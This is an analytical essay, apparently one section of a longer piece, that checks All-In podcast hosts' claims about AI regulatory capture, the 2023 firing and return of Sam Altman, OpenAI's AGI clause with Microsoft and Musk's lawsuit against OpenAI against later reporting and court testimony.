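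The evidence on Altman's motive is mixed. He told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. OpenAI later disclosed that he had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. Such a small financial interest weakens the case for a direct financial motive, although a chief executive has other reasons to want his company to win. Marcus, who sat beside Altman, told the senators that Altman's fears were obviously sincere. That was only an impression, but it carries some weight because Marcus was a critic. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would be able to train the most advanced models and that there was some benefit in having fewer companies to watch. That remark is consistent with both a concern for safety and a wish to limit competition.

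TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 to soften the EU's AI Act, citing documents obtained from the European Commission. OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, but he took this back within days.

This makes it hard to believe that OpenAI was eager for regulation in general. But it is poor evidence for Sacks's version, because softer European rules for general-purpose models would have helped OpenAI's smaller competitors too. It fits better with what Altman told Hirono. OpenAI seems to have wanted light rules for the models it was selling and strict rules for models that nobody had built yet, which would have little effect on it in the meantime.

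For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a broader study of regulatory capture, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts mostly feared that the industry would use its influence to get weak regulation or none. Fifteen of them described companies setting the agenda, and thirteen described direct advocacy. The interviews can't establish what any company intended, but they show that these experts were worried about nearly the opposite of what worried Sacks. Their version of capture could apply to venture capitalists who argue against regulation.

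### Would a licence have blocked rivals?

Altman's proposed exemptions matter most to the claim about effects. If the tests, audits and lawyers for a licence had cost $5 million, that would have been twenty-five times what MosaicML spent on training MPT-7B, but less than 5% of the cost of GPT-4, which Altman had put at over $100 million. Requiring a licence for every model would have put companies like MosaicML out of business. An exemption for smaller models would have protected them, since MPT-7B took roughly one five-hundredth of the computing that outsiders estimate for GPT-4.

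Altman's exemption was weak because it covered only "less capable" models. An open-source model good enough to compete with OpenAI's best would still have needed a licence. Meta, which published such a model in July 2024, could easily have paid for one. But Altman wanted an agency that could withdraw licences, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A cautious agency might therefore have refused to license strong open models at all.

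The second claim is stronger than the first because licensing could have protected OpenAI from its most dangerous open-source competitors even if Altman meant what he said about sparing them. Congress never passed such a law, so this prediction remains untested.

### Bill Gurley's talk and Biden's order

Other investors soon made the same charge. In July 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in AI. When Fortune (2023) asked which companies he meant, his firm declined to give examples.

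Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark named companies more readily in a September talk on regulatory capture at the All-In Summit, the hosts' conference. His best example involved Tropos Networks, a Benchmark investment whose wireless equipment let cities offer free Wi-Fi downtown. Hundreds of mayors were excited about it. Gurley said Verizon and Comcast then used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected them from such competition, and Fortune (2023) reported that similar rules spread to other states.

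Gurley then showed a headline about Altman's testimony on screen and said, "Sam's just getting started." Fortune quoted him accusing the companies meeting with the government of spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat."

Tropos is a good case of regulatory capture because the incumbents paid for the lobbying and the laws hurt the newcomer. In Altman's case, Gurley could show only that an industry leader had asked for regulation. There was no law to examine, and Altman had spoken up for open source at the hearing the headline was about. Gurley was also an investor who had lost out to regulation once and had an interest in not doing so again.

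President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first federal rule to set a threshold of the kind Altman had described. Anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations) had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests, but did not need a licence or any other permission.

On the day of the order, Sacks wrote on X that America's great asset had been a completely free market in software development, and that it had just ended. The hosts discussed the order on the podcast that week. Sacks was exaggerating. By outside estimates, no model then on the market had reached the threshold, and GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that much computation. The large Llama model that Meta published the following summer used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, also well below the threshold. Sacks's concern made more sense if it was about what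 might come next, since a government that collects test results may later want to act on them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before it was clear whether that would happen.

### Altman's retreat from licensing

Altman came on All-In in May 2024 for *In conversation with Sam Altman*. One of the hosts told him that OpenAI had first said AI was too important for one company to own, then decided it was too dangerous for anyone else to see, and that a cynic could see this as a commercial decision. Altman answered that OpenAI had released ChatGPT so that the world could see what was coming. He thought open-source models had a role and wanted a good one that would run on his phone.

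Later in the interview he still supported an agency, preferably an international one, that would test the most powerful systems much as regulators test aircraft. But he said he was very nervous about overreach and suggested the agency might look only at models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion. Either threshold would have exempted every existing model in 2024, including OpenAI's.

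A year later Altman had given up the idea of prior approval. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him what would happen if the United States required AI companies to get government approval in advance. Altman, who had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, said it would be "disastrous". The new administration wanted less regulation, but he had begun to retreat from his 2023 position while Biden was still president.

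Early 2025 was a strange time to drop licensing if its purpose was to block rivals, because OpenAI had more to fear from open source than ever. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had published an open model that came close to OpenAI's best. But Altman may have judged that Congress would no longer pass a licensing law, and OpenAI had found another argument to use against DeepSeek. In March it urged the White House to consider banning models produced in China on security grounds. A ban would have removed a competitor, and the proposal is better evidence for Sacks's suspicion than anything Altman said in 2023.

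### Sacks in the White House

Sacks was able to act on his views as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He helped write the administration's AI action plan of July 2025, which encouraged open models. He then moved to the president's council of science advisers, which Friedberg also joined. The hosts celebrated in All-In Podcast's *Anthropic's Generational Run, OpenAI Panics, AI Moats, Meta Loses Lawsuits* (2026).

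In October 2025, while in office, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups. The next month he went on the podcast of Andreessen's firm, a16z, to discuss what *David Sacks* (2025) calls a "regulatory capture playbook".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a public statement that October. He said startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He pointed to SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, whose main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He said the company preferred a single federal standard but would not wait for Congress.

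Amodei had the better argument about SB 53's effects. The law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a licence, and it would have exempted a company like MosaicML. Sacks's complaint about many states passing different laws was more reasonable, because a startup that sells across the country may have to follow all of them. Neither man could prove anything about Anthropic's motives.

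Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* countered that Sacks did not seem bothered by regulatory capture of his own. He was an investor who had joined the government, and the White House had given him ethics waivers so he could advise on AI while still holding some investments in the field. This doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic, but anyone who judges Altman or Amodei guilty of regulatory capture by their motives would have to judge Sacks guilty too.

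### A FINRA for AI

The argument started again in 2026 over the plan for an industry body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. In *Lawfare*, Thomas (2026) traced the idea from his own April proposal, through the federal oversight plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published in June, to Demis Hassabis's July essay. Google's plan already used the FINRA structure. Altman called Hassabis's idea "thoughtful", so he had come back to supporting some form of oversight. Sacks also thought it had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly, according to Fortune (2026).

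Within weeks Sacks had turned against it. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported that he described a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" on All-In on 21 August. In his account, the body would start with voluntary standards and pre-release tests, the standards would become compulsory, and open models would lose out.

This was a stronger case than the one he had made against Altman in 2023. Altman had proposed a public agency, whereas the industry would pay for this body, and three of the largest developers had already published their own designs for federal oversight. The arrangement resembles what George Stigler described, in which an industry obtains regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. FINRA membership is compulsory, so there was reason to think an AI version might not stay voluntary. Tests before release would cause the same trouble for open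 models as licences would have.

That same month Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't address the worry about newcomers. Air travel, for example, is safe and popular, but two companies make most of the large passenger jets.

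By September Sacks was again arguing about motives. After a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, prompting new calls for reform, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). In a CBS News interview he called the fear of AI a "panic" and said that developers were responsible for making their products safe.

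Palihapitiya has moved closer to Sacks's position. In 2023 he dismissed Friedberg's warning that regulation would send AI businesses to other countries, but on the August 2026 episode he said that too many restrictions could drive capital abroad and make American investment "go off of a cliff". He was objecting to excessive rules and may still accept some oversight. In 2023, however, he was willing to delay each new product for weeks while a government body examined it.

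## The firing and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, six months after he testified to the Senate. Four of the six directors voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

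- 17 November: The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours.
- 19 November: Talks about Altman's return broke down, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati.
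- 20 November: Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman.
- 21–22 November: Overnight, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

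The directors did not explain what the lack of candour involved, as Columbia Journalism Review pointed out. They also had not warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Nadella testified in 2026 that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least", Courthouse News reported.

All-In took a week off during the crisis, so the hosts didn't discuss it on the podcast until 1 December. On the day of the firing, Calacanis recorded an hour-long emergency episode of his other show, This Week in Startups, with the entrepreneur Sunny Madra, titled *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI, chaos ensues!* (2023). He told listeners that he knew Altman socially and that both had been scouts for the venture firm Sequoia.

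### Episode 155 and the Q* theory

The hosts discussed OpenAI for about twenty-six minutes at the end of episode 155, after an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The transcription company Fireflies published a transcript, *All-In Podcast E155*. The company's software attributed most of Sacks's remarks to Carlson, but the hosts address each other often enough that readers can tell who is speaking.

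Sacks gave the most detailed explanation of the firing. He relied on a Reuters report that researchers had written to the board about Q*, a new method that let a language model solve grade-school mathematics accurately. Earlier models predicted the next word and could state a wrong sum as fluently as a right one. Sacks argued that Q* was a major step towards AGI because mathematical reasoning underlies physics, chemistry and encryption, and that OpenAI could improve it with more computing power. Altman was reportedly in the Middle East at the time, raising billions for a chip company. Sacks thought Sutskever had panicked at the combination of Q* and the fundraising, and that the board was already concerned about Altman's other activities.

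Calacanis found this convincing. Friedberg said he had no idea whether it was true, and when Calacanis asked him to explain the science, he said he didn't know enough. Palihapitiya offered no theory, but he expected a real reason to emerge because he had worked with D'Angelo at Facebook for years and said D'Angelo was not "an irrational, emotional person".

Friedberg was right to be cautious. The Verge had reported on 22 November, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. Sacks could have known this when he called Q* the best theory. Sacks was right about the technology, though. Reuters later reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

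### The share sale and the staff letter

The hosts' explanation of how Altman won was better supported. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, up from about $29 billion in January. Palihapitiya said the employees realised that the value would disintegrate without Altman, and did what was in their own best interest.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and supplied the computers that trained them, so employees who moved there could have continued much of the same work. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay. The directors could legally refuse to reinstate Altman, but that might have left OpenAI with almost no staff.

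Sacks called Altman's campaign "a textbook counter coup operation". Employees had posted heart emojis and the slogan that OpenAI was nothing without its people. Sacks took the slogan as a threat, and Palihapitiya joked that it was also a formula in a spreadsheet. Later testimony supports Sacks's view that the campaign was organised. McCauley told the court in Musk's 2026 lawsuit that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman also kept in touch with Murati while he was out. When he asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," in a text that Fortune (2026) described as the source of countless memes.

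The sale gave even employees who were indifferent to Altman a reason to want him back, but it cannot explain the whole letter. People also sign such letters because they like their boss or because nobody has told them why he has gone. Palihapitiya correctly predicted that the sale would go through at the same valuation. Thrive Capital led the purchase, which closed in February 2024. Sellers did well, but they would have made far more by waiting, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

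Friedberg thought the staff's victory would encourage employees elsewhere to make joint demands in public. Sacks answered that the tactic was old and that boards usually give in when over 90% of the workforce threatens to leave.

### What came out about the firing

Palihapitiya said the story was "too juicy" to stay secret and that the two departing outside directors had strong incentives to talk. Friedberg also expected people to dig up more about Altman. Both were right, although much of the best evidence came from sworn testimony rather than the "leak after leak" Palihapitiya had predicted.

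Toner gave her account on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said two executives had described his behaviour to the board as psychological abuse. Calacanis had suggested in episode 155 that the directors could simply have asked Altman to tell them about his deals in advance. But Toner said they no longer believed what he told them and expected him to undermine the board as soon as he suspected anything.

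The strongest evidence against the theory of a sudden panic comes from Sutskever, whose concerns began too early for a breakthrough in November 2023 to have caused them. That autumn he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material, including screenshots, came from Murati. At the trial Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

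Murati also testified, by video, that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* describes one example, in which Altman told her the legal department had decided that OpenAI's safety board did not need to review a model awaiting release. When she checked with the department's head, Jason Kwon, he gave a different account.

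Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, but they made their complaints before they had those companies. A better reason for doubt is that Sutskever relied heavily on Murati for events he had not seen himself. He acknowledged in his October 2025 deposition that he should have looked for first-hand knowledge.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted hastily, without making a full inquiry or letting him respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the complaints.

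Fear of AI mattered because it made Altman's alleged dishonesty more serious to the directors. They needed accurate information from him to judge whether any model was safe. McCauley testified that there were growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the company just as the stakes for AI safety were rising. Sacks supposed that the directors feared a particular model, but they do not seem to have.

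Altman gave his account in *In conversation with Sam Altman* in May 2024, about two weeks before Toner spoke. He was in a Las Vegas hotel room for the Formula 1 weekend when he got a text, and the board called him the next day. By that evening he had flown home and was fairly happy with the idea of doing AGI research elsewhere. The following morning a couple of directors called him about coming back. He strongly disagreed with their decision but said he had "never once doubted their integrity". According to The Mendocino Voice, he still refused in court two years later to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and called it miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

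The hosts could have pressed Altman harder. Calacanis did ask whether the directors had distrusted his many side projects, and Altman replied that any device or chip company would belong to OpenAI. He said he had taken no equity because the board needed a majority of members without a financial interest. He now wished he had taken some, since people kept looking for a hidden motive. But nobody asked him about OpenAI removing him as owner of its startup fund, which Reuters had reported the month before.

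### Could a nonprofit board control OpenAI?

Sacks concluded in episode 155 that OpenAI's structure had "completely failed". He argued that the directors either had a good reason and did not explain it or had no good reason, and that either would be incompetent. The first possibility now looks closer to the truth. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

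The hosts could not have known how awkward it would have been for the board to explain the firing. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the directors felt unable to disclose that some of their most detailed evidence came from Murati. They had just made her interim chief executive, and she was one of the people asking them to justify the firing.

Sacks and Calacanis also argued more generally for the profit motive. Sacks cited Adam Smith's remark that we rely on the butcher and the baker for dinner because they profit from serving us. Without the profit motive, he said, people pursue political agendas. Calacanis thought giving employees shares that rise in price was the best way anyone had found to run an organisation, and complained that the board had no venture capitalist on it.

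Adam Smith's butcher has customers who can taste the meat and go elsewhere, but OpenAI's founders were worried about harm to people who might never buy anything from it. A share price does not protect those people, which is why the founders had given the nonprofit control. The crisis did show that legal control is of little use if the employees, the investors and the supplier of the computers all oppose the board. But that is a problem of bargaining power, and a venture capitalist on the board would have solved it only by taking the investors' side.

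After the 2024 interview, Sacks said there had clearly been a "culture clash" between directors from the nonprofit world and those from startups. The vote does not fit that division well, because among the directors who voted to remove Altman, D'Angelo ran a technology company, McCauley had run one, and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI.

Sacks also predicted that Altman would "consolidate his control" within months because he had the staff's total loyalty. The forecast was largely right, as Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 and both Sutskever and Murati had left the company by that autumn. Sacks's reasoning was weaker, because Murati and Sutskever had both signed the staff letter despite having supplied the case against Altman, so signing it did not prove loyalty to him.

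Altman did not get everything he wanted, as Sacks had expected. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Calacanis had asked in episode 155 whether Altman would turn OpenAI into a for-profit company and give the nonprofit some of the equity. The October 2025 restructuring came close to this, giving the nonprofit about 26% of the shares, but the nonprofit also kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

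Those directors can still dismiss Altman, so Sacks was legally wrong when he said the board could "never fire Sam again". His forecast has held so far, though, and Altman was still chief executive when the Musk trial ended in May 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Calacanis predicted that Altman would come on the show within weeks, but it took more than five months.

### The AGI clause

Palihapitiya was also interested in the board's power under the AGI clause in the Microsoft deal. The board could cut Microsoft off from new models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft could have kept selling products built on GPT-4, but the directors had reason to expect it to fight the decision, which could have denied it the most valuable thing OpenAI ever made.

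Palihapitiya described the clause as a "kill switch on the commercial business". This was an overstatement, because OpenAI could have continued to sell the new model itself. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat on the board after the crisis, but this would not have let it block a declaration of AGI. The directors may also have had less freedom to declare AGI than the hosts assumed. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate $100 billion in profit. OpenAI was losing money and was far from that target.

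Palihapitiya was certain that the clause would end in court and said that, as a director, he would want "a gazillion trillion dollars of insurance". He thought Altman had been clever to return without a board seat because the liability would fall on others. But Musk named Altman as a defendant when he sued at the end of February 2024, about a week before Altman rejoined the board.

Musk's first complaint raised the clause, alleging that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. The prediction-tracking page *In conversation with Tucker Carlson, plus OpenAI chaos explained* (2025) counts Palihapitiya's forecast as correct on this basis. But Musk withdrew that complaint in June 2024 and sued again in federal court, and no judge or jury ever decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

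The companies instead negotiated the clause away, according to their statements, which Willison collected. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Under the April 2026 deal, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Microsoft had also hinted at disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon but took no legal action.

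### Musk's lawsuit

In March 2024, the hosts discussed Musk's suit in All-In's *Elon sues OpenAI, Apple's decline, TikTok ban, Bitcoin $100K*. Sacks, who said he had not read the filings, thought Musk felt cheated after giving more than $40 million to a nonprofit that then changed its purpose. He also thought it was fair to ask why every founder wouldn't start with tax-free donations and convert to a business later.

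Friedberg defended OpenAI soon after it published emails in which Musk accepted that it needed billions of dollars and a for-profit arm to raise the money. He compared OpenAI with the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, where his sister worked. The foundation put about $100 million into a company developing a drug and later sold its rights for $3.3 billion, which it could spend on more research. A host, apparently Calacanis, objected that the foundation had funded an outside company, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit had handed its own staff and inventions to its for-profit arm.

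Friedberg proposed two tests: whether the nonprofit owned a meaningful share of the business, and whether it still did charitable work. The nonprofit received 26% in 2025, above the 5% to 20% that one of the hosts had guessed, so OpenAI does fairly well on the first test. Sutskever's testimony also supports Friedberg. According to The Mendocino Voice, Sutskever said Musk had not objected to a for-profit structure but had insisted on control and most of the economic interest.

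At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jury and dismissed the case.

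Palihapitiya predicted in 2024 that the question of OpenAI's conversion would "get figured out in court" because so much money was at stake, but the court did not settle it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the time limit barred both of Musk's main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped with any breach, and they did not need to consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had damaged his own case by trying to hire away its employees for a rival.

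OpenAI's victory therefore did not establish that the conversion was proper. It also did not clear Altman of misleading the old board, a question the jury did not have to decide. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.
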